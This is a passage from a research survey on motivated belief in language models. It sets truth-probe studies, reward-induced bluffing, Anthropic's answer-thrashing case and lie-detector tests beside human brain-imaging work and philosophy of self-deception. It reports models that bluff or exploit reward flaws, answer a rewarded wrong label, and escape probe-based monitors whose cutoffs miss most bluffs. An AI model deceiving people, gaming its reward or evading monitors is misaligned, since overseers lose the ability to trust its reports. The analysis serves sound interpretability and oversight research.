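Suppose the reward for the bluff is 0.5. If the reward for a correct list is also 0.5, the average reward for honesty is 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.385, which is less than for the bluff. If the reward for a correct list is 0.7, the average for honesty rises to 0.54, which is more than for the bluff.

The experiments followed this rule fairly closely. Across seven setups, including code checking and school mathematics, no run in which honest answers earned more reward on average ended in collapse (at most 20% honest answers). Runs slightly below the threshold sometimes recovered, because practice made the model's lists correct more often. The derivable puzzles added to the early pressure to bluff by rewarding the same word where it was the right answer, so some of the false answers came from a habit that spread from those puzzles.

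Before this training, the researchers fitted a truth probe to separate derivable from underivable puzzles and then kept it fixed. On ten models that had collapsed, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so it nearly always scored a derivable puzzle above an underivable one. But with its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, just as the models did. In the runs that ended honest, including those that had fallen and recovered, the same cutoff was 91% to 99.6% accurate.

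A monitor that relied on the old cutoff would therefore have missed most of the bluffs, even though the model still encoded the information needed to detect them. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model stops reporting the truth but still represents it. They used the original probe unchanged, so a new direction can't explain the high AUROC. They contrast this with Nabi's finding that a refitted probe can stay accurate after GRPO even though its direction has rotated.

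The rise in the scores has at least two explanations. The model had answered almost all of the puzzles honestly when they fitted the probe, so truth and the expected answer coincided, as they do on the ally trials in Jayabahu's game. Suppose the score is the sum of a truth signal, +2 or −2, and a signal for the coming answer, +3 or −3:

| Model | Puzzle | Truth signal | Answer signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
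| Before training | derivable | +2 | +3 | 5 |
| Before training | underivable | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Collapsed | derivable | +2 | +3 | 5 |
| Collapsed | underivable | −2 | +3 | 1 |

The invented collapsed model represents the truth exactly as before. Its score for underivable puzzles rises above zero only because its answer has changed, and the ranking stays perfect, so this would be override. Alternatively, the truth signal itself may have weakened, which would be a partial representation shift. Training a new probe on puzzles where the truth and the model's answer differ could help distinguish the two.

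The high AUROC has another possible explanation. A collapsed model might assign "derivable" a probability of 99.9% on derivable puzzles and 98% on underivable ones. A probe that measured only this probability would still rank the puzzles correctly. Comparing the probe's ranking with a ranking by answer probability would show whether the probe adds anything. Even if it doesn't, the difference between 99.9% and 98% would mean that the network retains some information about which puzzles are derivable.

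This test is stronger in one respect than Jayabahu's main game, because the model has to work out whether the goal follows instead of reading the secret bit in the prompt.

### Rewarded errors inside a commercial model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes *answer thrashing*, in which the model's reasoning switches back and forth between two answers during training. In one case, the correct area of a triangle was 24, but a wrong label in the training data gave 48 a higher reward. The model computed 24 several times, wrote that it kept putting 48 by accident, and finally answered 48.

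Anthropic examined this transcript with an attribution graph and an activation oracle. An attribution graph traces which internal features led to an output, where a feature is a pattern of activation that tends to respond to one concept. In this case, the graph linked the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. It described the activations at a token in the problem statement as representing a familiar geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Anthropic interprets both results as signs that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

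This explains where 48 came from, and it resembles biased retrieval, because the network retrieved the rewarded answer before working through the problem. But the model also computed and wrote down the right answer, so the reward had not removed its ability to solve the problem. It is less clear whether the network marked 48 as false. The closest internal evidence is a feature for admitting one's own mistakes, which was active in many thrashing transcripts, but that feature may only respond to sentences in which the model has just called its answer a mistake.

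Anthropic did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. It discusses answer thrashing again in the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Reward can also strengthen signals related to truth. Anthropic compared versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of post-training and found that features for uncertainty, misinformation and factual accuracy became more active on tests of whether the model admits it doesn't know something. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of sycophancy. Anthropic picked these examples by hand from the features that changed most, and didn't test whether these features made the model's answers more honest.

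A general deception signal seems less useful for catching rewarded errors. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) built a deception direction from 80 pairs of contrasting texts and tracked it in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B as the models learned to exploit flaws in their reward. Scores on this direction rose only slightly, and the scores of cheating and honest responses overlapped considerably. Scores on a direction for taking shortcuts rose much more. Either the models did not represent their cheating as deception, or the deception direction missed the form that deception took.

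### Lying and indifference

The collapsed puzzle models answer "derivable" almost regardless of the puzzle, so their answers hardly depend on the truth, even though the probe can still read it. This is close to Frankfurt's indifference. Two of Jayabahu's reward-trained models were similar, since they gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. The models that learned the game must use the bit, because they give rivals its opposite almost every time, which a constant answer could not do. They behave like liars, and a belief measure that followed the bit would give them an index near 0 on rival trials.

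Liang and colleagues' assistant falls between these cases, since its claims still vary with the product table but much less than before. We can't tell from the claims alone whether it consults the table and contradicts it, or often answers without consulting it. Researchers could find out with activation patching. In a scenario where the table lists the feature as absent, they could replace the activations that carry this entry with those from a scenario where the feature is present. If the false claim stayed exactly as likely, that would suggest the assistant is indifferent to the entry. If the wording or confidence of the claim changed, the entry must have influenced the reply, and a truth probe on the same tokens could then test whether the network represented the claim as false while making it.

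## What brain imaging shows about human motivated reasoning

When a salesperson overstates what a television can do, the sales talk alone doesn't show whether they know better or have come to believe the claim. Psychologists have the same difficulty with any answer that suits the person who gives it, so some have looked for evidence in the brain. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after nerve cells in an area become more active. Each measurement averages over a very large number of cells in a cube of tissue about 3 mm across.

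### Partisans and firm beliefs

Westen et al. (2006), in *Neural bases of motivated reasoning*, scanned 30 committed partisans during the 2004 US presidential election. They judged threatening information, such as a contradiction between a politician's words and actions, about their own candidate, the opposing candidate or a neutral figure. According to Bownds (2006), Republicans readily saw the contradictions in John Kerry's statements but not in George W. Bush's, while supporters of both parties reasoned similarly about neutral figures.

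Threats to a participant's own candidate were associated with more activity in several regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the insula. Regions linked to unemotional reasoning and to deliberate control of emotion showed no such increase. Westen et al. infer that reasoning with an emotional stake differs in kind from reasoning without one. However, according to the review *Motivated explanation*, the posterior cingulate and precuneus responded to contradictions regardless of the politician's party.

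Prior beliefs could also explain the behaviour. A Republican who already thinks Bush is honest has some reason to expect an innocent explanation for a contradiction, even without wanting to find one.

Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, studied 40 committed liberals. Each read eight political statements that they strongly agreed with ("Abortion should be legal") and eight non-political ones ("Thomas Edison invented the light bulb"). After reading five counterarguments to each statement, they rated their agreement again on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement fell by 0.31 points for political statements and 1.28 for the others. Several weeks later, it was still 0.20 and 0.75 points below the original ratings, respectively.

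Challenges to political beliefs produced more activity in the default mode network, regions that are active when people think about themselves or turn their attention inward. Challenges to non-political beliefs produced more activity in the orbitofrontal and dorsolateral prefrontal cortices, which help people replace old associations with new ones. People who resisted the counterarguments more had more activity in the amygdala (r = 0.36) and part of the insula (r = 0.35). Kaplan and colleagues conclude that emotion plays a role in resisting persuasion, and suggest that these structures may signal a threat to a belief much as they signal a physical threat.

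The evidence that emotion plays a role is weak. The researchers tested four regions, and with 40 people neither correlation would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. They also measured individual resistance only on the non-political statements, because the political ratings barely changed.

Resisting the arguments was sometimes reasonable, because the researchers had exaggerated or distorted some of them to make them more compelling. For example, participants read that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, when it had fewer. Kaplan and colleagues also concede that participants may have known more about politics than about the other topics and had counterarguments ready.

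### Paying people to want a face

Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues (2019) used a task with a known correct answer. Thirty people in a scanner saw pictures that blended a face with a scene, and said which of the two was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on the answer. If a teammate bet on "face", the participant's payoffs in cents were:

| Picture | Participant says "face" | Participant says "scene" |
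|---|---|---|
| Mostly face | +50 | +40 |
| Mostly scene | −40 | −30 |

The participant should therefore hope for a face, but has no financial reason to report one falsely, because the correct answer always pays 10 cents more than the wrong one. The researchers also told participants that the bettor hadn't seen the picture and would never learn their answer. So the bet gave them no evidence about the picture and no reason to please anyone, whereas a user's opinion can give a language model both.

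Participants still leaned toward the category they hoped for, reporting more scenes when a teammate had bet on "scene" than when the teammate had bet on "face". The effect reversed when the bet came from an opponent, so it didn't come from just reading the word "scene". Participants with a stronger bias tended to earn less (r = −0.49). Another 28 people tested outside the scanner showed the same pattern of bias.

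### Separating the response from the evidence

A *drift-diffusion model* describes a choice between two options as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. Call the running total x. It starts at z, and in each short interval Δt it changes by

Δx = v Δt + noise

The drift v is the average rate at which the evidence x accumulates. The person answers "scene" if x reaches an upper threshold a, and "face" if it reaches 0.

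Wanting to see a scene could affect this process in two ways. It could move the starting point z closer to a, so that the person needs less evidence to answer "scene" (a response bias). It could also raise the drift v, so that the same picture supplies more evidence for a scene (a perceptual bias). Both make people answer "scene" more often, but they affect response times differently.

As an invented example, take a picture that is half face and half scene, with a = 2 and noise that has a variance of 1 per unit of time:

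| Bias | z | v | "Scene" answers | Mean time for "scene" | Mean time for "face" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Response | 1.2 | 0 | 60% | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Perceptual | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The percentages alone aren't enough to tell the two biases apart. With the response bias, "scene" answers come sooner because the total has less distance to cover. With the perceptual bias and a central starting point, both answers take equally long on average.

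Leong and colleagues fitted four versions of the model to their participants' answers and reaction times. The version with both biases fitted best, scoring 12,535 on a measure where lower is better. The version with only a perceptual bias scored 12,546, the version with only a response bias scored 12,619, and the version with no bias scored 12,735. The 95% interval for the shift in starting point just included zero (−0.003 to 0.105), while the interval for the drift did not (0.015 to 0.168). These results support a perceptual bias more firmly than a response bias.

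### Brain signals for each bias

The brain data gave separate evidence on each bias. In people with a larger response bias, the nucleus accumbens, a small structure that responds to expected rewards, was more active when they gave the answer they hoped for than when they gave the other one. The difference appeared about two seconds before the picture did, so pleasure at seeing the desired category can't have caused it.

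To measure the perceptual bias, Leong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on activity in the visual areas to tell whether a person was looking at a face or a scene. The training data came from a separate task with unmixed pictures, where participants judged whether faces were male or female and whether scenes were indoors or outdoors. They never answered "face" or "scene" in that task, so the classifier couldn't learn a signal for those answers. This is much like training a truth probe on neutral statements and then freezing it.

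The classifier's estimates on the blended pictures rose with the actual proportion of scene, so it still measured what it should. The estimates were also higher when participants hoped for a scene than when they hoped for a face. This effect was modest overall (p = 0.04), and when participants were split by behaviour, it appeared only in the more biased half. Across all 30 participants, the bias in the classifier's estimates correlated at 0.69 with the bias in their answers.

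Leong and colleagues then tested whether each brain signal followed one bias or the other. These are the regression coefficients, with 95% intervals:

| Brain signal | Response bias | Perceptual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens activity | 0.47 (0.12 to 0.83) | 0.07 (−0.29 to 0.42) |
| Shift in the visual classifier | 0.26 (−0.07 to 0.58) | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) |

The researchers describe two separate mechanisms because only one coefficient in each row is clearly above zero. But the intervals within each row overlap, so these data from 30 people only suggest that the mechanisms are separate.

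This is the closest human counterpart to the question of whether pressure changes a model's output or its representations. The shift in the visual classifier resembles representation shift, and the researchers had shown that the classifier was valid for blended pictures. Response bias is a looser match for override, because a shifted starting point favours one answer before any evidence arrives.

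### Does motivation change only where people look?

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) dispute the perceptual half of this result in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*. They had 20 people follow two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and say which was faster. These eye movements usually follow perceived speed, so they can reveal perception without a report. When one answer paid more, people's reports shifted toward it (a bias of 1.75 on the researchers' scale), but their eye movements didn't (0.04).

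This experiment doesn't reproduce the conditions of the betting game, because it paid different amounts for different correct answers. A participant might earn 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot but only 1 cent for correctly choosing the second, so choosing the first pays more on average whenever it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being faster. A person could deliberately shift their reports to earn more, and Leong and colleagues had already suggested that such payoffs change responses without changing perception.

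The objection about gaze is stronger. Wolf and colleagues showed people ambiguous pictures, including blends of faces and houses. People tended to glance at a face's eyes before they reported seeing the face. When the researchers made 24 people look between the eyes, a blend looked balanced at 43% face, compared with 49% when people looked at a prominent part of the house.

Hoping for a face could therefore lead people to look at the eyes, which might raise face-related activity in the visual areas without changing how the brain interprets its input. Wolf and colleagues suggest this might explain the imaging evidence, but they didn't scan anyone or repeat the betting game. Repeating the game in the scanner while participants keep their gaze fixed would test this explanation.

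They also argue that a change in drift need not be perceptual, since a preference for one response that grows during the trial would look the same. Leong and colleagues had acknowledged this problem and used the classifier to address it. The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* also concludes that motivation biases both perception and action, through distinct neural systems.

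If the gaze explanation is right, people's desires still affect what they see, by changing which evidence they collect. That is closer to biased retrieval, as when a persuasive passage redirects an attention head in Llama-3 to the option the passage promotes.

### Good news and bad news

Motivation may also affect how people revise their beliefs. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people adjust their estimates of future risks more after good news than after bad news. For example, someone who puts their risk of burglary at 40% and learns that the average is 30% might lower their estimate by 8 points, to 32%. If they had started at 20%, the same news might raise it by only 3 points, to 23%.

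The commentary *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism* accepted the result but warned against testing only unpleasant events. Good news about an unpleasant event always means a lower probability, so a general reluctance to raise estimates would look like optimism. Good news about a pleasant event means a higher probability, so optimism and a reluctance to raise estimates predict opposite results.

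Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that people update estimates of their own risk unevenly under different definitions of good news. People also update estimates of risk in the general population unevenly, but their prior beliefs could explain this. After Shah and colleagues claimed that this optimistic bias doesn't exist, Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, argued that their methods were flawed and reported that the bias holds for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

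The evidence for a related bias, unrealistic optimism about one's own risk compared with other people's, has held up less well. People tend to rate their risk as lower than the average person's, but this can be accurate. If 10 people in 100 have a 50% risk of some illness and the other 90 have a 1% risk, the average risk is 5.9%, so 90 of the 100 are right to say that theirs is below average. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts in such comparisons and found no remaining optimism. These studies concern comparisons with other people, so they don't settle the dispute over updating.

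Another experiment connects these beliefs to drift-diffusion models. As Neuroscience News reports in *People's motivations bias how they gather information*, participants had to work out which of two states they were in, one more desirable than the other, and earned the most by being accurate. They collected less evidence before concluding that they were in the desirable state than the other one. The researchers' model included both a response bias and a bias in how people processed the evidence.

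### Reverse inference

Westen's account of partisans depends on inferring their feelings from activity in brain regions. In an article from the Association for Psychological Science, he describes motivated judgments as "doubly reinforcing" because they reduce negative emotions and also bring a reward. Inferring a mental process from activity in a region is called *reverse inference*. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that it isn't deductively valid but can provide some evidence. That evidence is stronger when the region responds more selectively to the process.

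Bayes' rule shows why. For a feeling of threat and activity in the amygdala,

P(threat | active) = P(active | threat) × P(threat) / P(active)

As an invented example, suppose that the amygdala is active in 80% of tasks that involve threat and 40% of those that don't, and that threat and no threat are equally likely beforehand. Seeing activity then raises the probability of threat from 50% to 67%. If the amygdala were active in only 10% of tasks without threat, the probability would rise to 89%. Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that the amygdala activity they found might reflect doubt about the arguments, since the amygdala responds to untrustworthy people too.

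Using a truth probe to read a network's beliefs is also a reverse inference, because it takes a high score as evidence that the network represents a claim as true. That evidence is weak if the probe is unselective, like the one in Jayabahu's game that followed the expected answer. Brain researchers also use decoders, which predict a label from a pattern of activity much as a probe does. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, urges caution about expecting decoding to solve the problem of reverse inference.

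Henson (2006) describes a complementary method, *forward inference*, which uses qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between competing theories. The betting game comes close to this, because if motivation affected only responses, hoping for a scene should not have changed activity in the visual areas.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers have evidence of what people want that doesn't depend on the disputed answer. Participants care about money outside the laboratory, partisans had chosen their side before the scan, and activity in the nucleus accumbens rose before the picture appeared. Promising a model a reward in a prompt doesn't by itself show that the model wants anything.

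Language models allow far more exact experiments than human brains do. Researchers can read every activation in a model, replace the output of a single attention head and see whether the answer changes. The human studies described here only observed brain activity, so the correlation between the visual classifier and people's answers doesn't show that one caused the other. Researchers can also rerun a model on the same question with only the user's opinion removed. A person who sees the same picture twice may remember it, so Leong and colleagues had to compare averages over 160 different trials per person.

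The rewards usually differ as well. Jayabahu's models earned points for giving rivals a false answer, and customer ratings reward an assistant for pleasing claims. These resemble the human experiments in which one answer pays more, so changing responses is a sensible strategy. In a closer copy of the betting game, researchers would tell a model that its team gains if a certain claim is true, state that the claim's truth doesn't depend on the reply, and score the model only for accuracy. A truth probe validated in the same prompts could then show whether the stake alone changes how the network represents the claim.

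## When a language model can be said to hold a motivated belief

In the betting game, Leong and colleagues knew which picture each participant hoped to see, and the bet carried no information about which picture was shown. The claim that a language model holds a motivated belief has to meet the same standard. The model must have an internal state that deserves to be called a belief, that state must have changed, and the incentive, not the evidence, must have caused the change.

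An invented example shows how these requirements differ. A coin toss assigns a quiz team the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the team wins the final if the statement is true. A team member explains this to a model and asks whether Sydney is the capital. The model answers "yes", although it answers "Canberra" without the story. Because a coin toss chose the statement, the team's stake in it is not evidence that it is true.

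### Why a probe score is not yet a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a language model could have beliefs even if it only predicts the next token. They say that researchers who deny this confuse a system's goal with its means. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans track the truth about many things because it helps them do that. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text, so whether a model does so is largely an empirical question.

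They are less hopeful about reading beliefs from probes. They trained small neural-network classifiers on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements about several subjects. The classifiers were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of training. On negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53% to 60%.

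Later probes have handled negation better, but Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to fix. Training a probe requires labels, so researchers must use claims that nobody disputes. On such claims, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and even "believed by person X", so the probe could have learned any of these. Under pressure from personas and users, these properties no longer coincide, and those are the cases where researchers want to rely on the probe.

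Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't both near 0.5. A probe that only detects the word "not" can do this perfectly. If it gives 0.97 to every sentence without a negation and 0.03 to every sentence with one, then "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" add up to 1, although the probe has the facts backwards. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, the averages at the last layer were 0.968 and 0.035, and accuracy across their training runs was between 50% and 57%. The difficulty is general, because for any sentence x and any property P

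Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency check as well as "true" does.

A probe can also be accurate without showing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster gets every price right by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe these forecasts or trade on them. The same problem applies to an ally-trained probe in Jayabahu's game when its predictions are reversed.

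### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The last column applies them to the quiz example.

| Standard | What it requires | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | "Paris is in France" scores as true and "Paris is in Peru" as false |
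| Coherence | It is logically consistent and survives rephrasing | If "Sydney is the capital" scores as true, "Canberra is the capital" scores as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding it works across subjects | A probe fitted on cities also sorts statements about chemistry |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | Editing the state changes which city the model names as the seat of parliament |

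Researchers look inside the network because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on language models. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one will earn them a dollar if it happens. Nobody can pay a model the dollar, and it isn't clear that the model would care about it.

Motivated beliefs are usually false, which makes the accuracy standard hard for them to meet. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than true, but chose truth, partly because it is easier to check and partly because true beliefs would help to explain why a model performs well. A motivated belief can therefore meet the standards only as an exception, in a representation that is accurate about everything the incentive doesn't affect.

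The use standard is the hardest to test because a deceiver also relies on true beliefs. A true belief can therefore lead to a false statement, so researchers must first work out how the model is using the belief.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along probe directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. They conclude that the results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by its function. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends this kind of attribution, arguing that a model meeting a functional definition of belief has a real mental property, though it may not involve the same experience or integration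 with the rest of a mind as human belief does.

That makes it reasonable to speak of belief as a working hypothesis. It doesn't settle any particular case, because a direction that meets the standards on neutral statements may not meet them after a quiz team has told the model what it hopes for.

### What makes a belief motivated

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes a traditional view on which self-deceivers lie to themselves as a liar lies to someone else, intentionally getting themselves to believe a claim they believe is false. On this view, it is hard to see how anyone could hold both beliefs at once, or how people could be fooled by a plan they know about.

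The philosopher Alfred Mele avoids both puzzles by dropping the intention and the contradictory beliefs. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats the relevant data in a motivationally biased way.
3. This treatment causes the belief, in the normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
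4. The data that the person has support the opposite claim better.

In one of Mele's examples, Sid wants Roz to love him. When she turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he thinks she is playing hard to get. His wish makes him misread the evidence. He doesn't first believe that Roz doesn't love him and then try to convince himself that she does.

Mele also draws on a theory that wishes have this effect because people test ideas in ways that help them avoid the errors they would find worst. Someone on the quiz team might accept that Sydney is the capital at 60% confidence but need 95% before accepting that it isn't. The theory also covers people who come to believe what they fear. A jealous husband may find it worse to trust an unfaithful wife than to suspect a faithful one, so thin evidence of an affair convinces him.

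Mele offers two further conditions for critics who want a stricter account. The person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false, and reaches the belief by reflective reasoning that they wrongly take to be properly directed. A model's written reasoning might contain evidence of reflective reasoning, but a probe can't show whether a thought is conscious.

Applying these conditions to a network requires a substitute for the wish. Incentive pressure can serve as one if the model demonstrably acts to get what the incentive offers. Without this restriction, any bias would count as motivated. *AI Deception* (2023) suggests that self-deception may have begun to emerge in models' written reasoning, and cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which the right answer to every example question in the prompt was (a). The model then produced convoluted arguments for (a) on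 a new question. It treated the data in a biased way, but nothing in the set-up rewarded (a) or made it desirable. This is closer to what Mele calls unmotivated bias, such as overestimating how common something is because examples come easily to mind.

### The quiz answer in all four patterns

Suppose researchers score statements in the quiz conversation on a scale where a typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. They also use interventions to find out which city the network retrieves for its answer. The model outputs "Yes" every time.

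| Pattern | "Sydney is the capital" | "Paris is in Peru" | "Paris is in France" | City fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Canberra |
| Biased retrieval | not measured | 0 | 1 | Sydney |
| Representation shift | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | Sydney |
| Probe failure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | not measured |

### Override

The argument that the model doesn't believe its answer runs as follows:

1. While the model answered, its network represented "Sydney is the capital" as false.
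2. That representation was the model's belief.
3. A speaker who believes that a claim is false cannot assert it sincerely.
4. So the model's "Yes" was insincere, and the model has no motivated belief about Sydney.

Whether premise 1 holds depends on where researchers read the activations. Signs of an error at the end of the prompt, like those Pandey found, don't guarantee a low score during the reply.

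Premise 2 requires the network to use the representation, which a probe alone can't show. Jayabahu's reward-trained model must have used the true bit, because it gave rivals the opposite bit. Yet pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction left nearly all its answers unchanged.

The philosopher Robert Audi would reject premise 3. On his view, as Mele reports it, self-deceived people unconsciously hold a true belief and sincerely declare the opposite. Override has the same structure, because the model represents the truth internally but states the preferred claim. A truth score can't distinguish Audi's self-deceiver from a liar, because it doesn't measure sincerity. But Audi also denies that self-deceived people believe the false claim, so he would dispute only the word "insincere", and override involves no motivated belief on either view.

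The quiz model could be insincere in several ways and still have the same probe scores. It could be acting like a liar who means to mislead, a subordinate who follows an order, or an actor who says lines that nobody is supposed to believe.

The gap between a probe and an output may not even be override. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with linear probes trained to recognise correct answers. They sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was, dividing the probabilities at one third and two thirds. These are invented cases:

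| Output's probability for the correct answer | Probe's probability for it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | "deception" |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | confabulation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | heterogeneity |

In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer confidently while the probe's confidence is low. In heterogeneity, the probe and the output do well on different questions. Only "deception", in the top row, resembles a model that registers one answer and gives another, and Liu and colleagues keep the word in quotation marks because they claim no intention behind it. They found many such cases in only one of three datasets, a collection of everyday true and false claims, where the probes also made many confident errors.

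Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the models had answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probes on two of the three datasets. A weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities, with weights chosen on separate questions, did better than the probe alone in four of six cases, so each contained information the other lacked.

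Nobody in that experiment pressed the models to answer falsely, so it can't show how often sycophantic answers are overrides. It does show that researchers need to rule out guessing, because a model that was guessing has no knowledge to override. In the quiz case, they would first check that without the team's story the model answers "Canberra" with high confidence and under several wordings.

### Biased retrieval

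Here someone might argue that the model did form the belief:

1. With the team's stake in the prompt, the network fetched "Sydney" where it would otherwise have fetched "Canberra".
2. A network represents whatever answer it fetches as true.
3. The stake caused the switch without adding evidence.
4. So the model formed a motivated belief that Sydney is the capital.

Researchers can establish premise 1 by intervening on attention heads, and the multiple-choice experiments come close to establishing it for a user's opinion.

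Premise 2 has much less support. A person who hears "Australia" in a word-association game may say "Sydney" without believing anything about capitals. Similarly, an attention head can copy the option a user has named without any assessment of whether it is correct. If a valid probe still scored the Sydney claim at 0.1, the model would have produced an answer without a matching belief. If the probe scored it at 0.9, the case would also be a representation shift. Most of the retrieval experiments didn't measure this, so they don't show which case occurred.

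Premise 3 fails in the existing cases for a different reason. The models in those experiments had read a user's opinion or a persuasive passage, and both are a kind of evidence. The coin toss in the quiz example rules out this explanation.

If all three premises did hold, the result would be much like Mele's case of Beth, a girl who wants to have been her father's favourite. She dwells on photographs of the two of them, pays little attention to other photographs, and comes to believe that she was. Mele counts people as self-deceived even when a biased search has left them with evidence that favours the false claim, so he doesn't treat condition 4 as necessary. It isn't obvious what "having" evidence means for a network, since "Canberra" remains in the weights and another prompt would bring it out.

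A language model may be more like a hungry cat that Mele discusses, who hears a noise as food falling into her bowl and runs to the kitchen. Her hunger has distorted what she perceives, but few people would call her self-deceived. The condition about reflective reasoning is meant to exclude such cases, and would also exclude an attention head that merely copies the nearest named option.

### Representation shift

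This pattern offers the best case for motivated belief:

1. A probe that is valid in this conversation scores "Sydney is the capital" as true.
2. The state that it measures meets the standards for belief well enough.
3. The stake caused the change, and evidence did not.
4. So the model holds a motivated belief that Sydney is the capital.

The definition of the pattern guarantees premise 1, but researchers have to establish it in real experiments. In character-trained models, the size of the shift that Sturgeon and colleagues measured depended heavily on whether they used the original probe or a refitted one.

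A single high score is not enough to establish premise 2. The score for Canberra should also fall, the high score should persist when the claim is rephrased, and the model should rely on the claim elsewhere, for instance by sending a tourist to Sydney to see the national parliament. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time, but they suggest it may be reasonable to require some stability within one conversation, so that new information doesn't generally dislodge a belief. Gemma's scores in the debate, which swung with each speaker, would do badly on this requirement.

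The main threat to premise 3 is that ordinary updating might explain the results. When false claims came to score as more true, the model had usually read them in training documents or a long conversation, so it may just have trusted the source too much. Emergent misalignment is different, because bad medical advice contains no claims about historical atrocities. But training on that advice didn't reward denying atrocities either, so this case lacks the incentive that a motivated belief requires.

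The possibility of role-play casts doubt on premise 2 instead. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play explains a dialogue agent's behaviour better than ascribing human mental states to it. On that reading, the quiz prompt casts the model as a loyal supporter, and the network represents Sydney as the capital from the supporter's point of view. Shanahan also worked on the study of the Gemma conversations, in which Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the flipped scores as role-play.

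Treating the state as a role fits the weak effect of openly fictional stories, but if the state governs everything the model says on a subject for the rest of a conversation, calling it a role explains where it came from without explaining how it differs from a belief. One possible difference is that a model that was only playing the supporter should be able to go back to answering "Canberra" when someone ends the game, without being given any new facts about Australia. Sturgeon and colleagues avoid the issue by using "belief" as shorthand for probe scores and behaviour under challenge. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs where that helps to predict what it does.

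### Probe failure

The argument in this pattern is shorter:

1. The score for "Sydney is the capital" rose from false to true.
2. The probe measures truth in this conversation.
3. So the network came to represent the claim as true.

Premise 2 is false, because the same probe scores "Paris is in Peru" as true. The argument therefore gives no reason to ascribe a motivated belief, or any other belief about Sydney, to the model, and no reason to deny one either, because an unreliable probe doesn't show that a belief is absent.

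Von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes failed when models played characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested the probes on 8,916 human-reviewed replies from three models.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. In an earlier test on 31 models that were prompted to lie, four detectors had worked better on the more capable models. On the trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't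 support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Changing the stake and nothing else

The betting game suggests the most informative test, which is to vary the incentive, hold the evidence fixed and check whether the model's internal representation of what is true changes with the incentive. The audience test did something similar with approval as the incentive, but it recorded only the model's answers. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe may have tracked the answer that their reward favoured.

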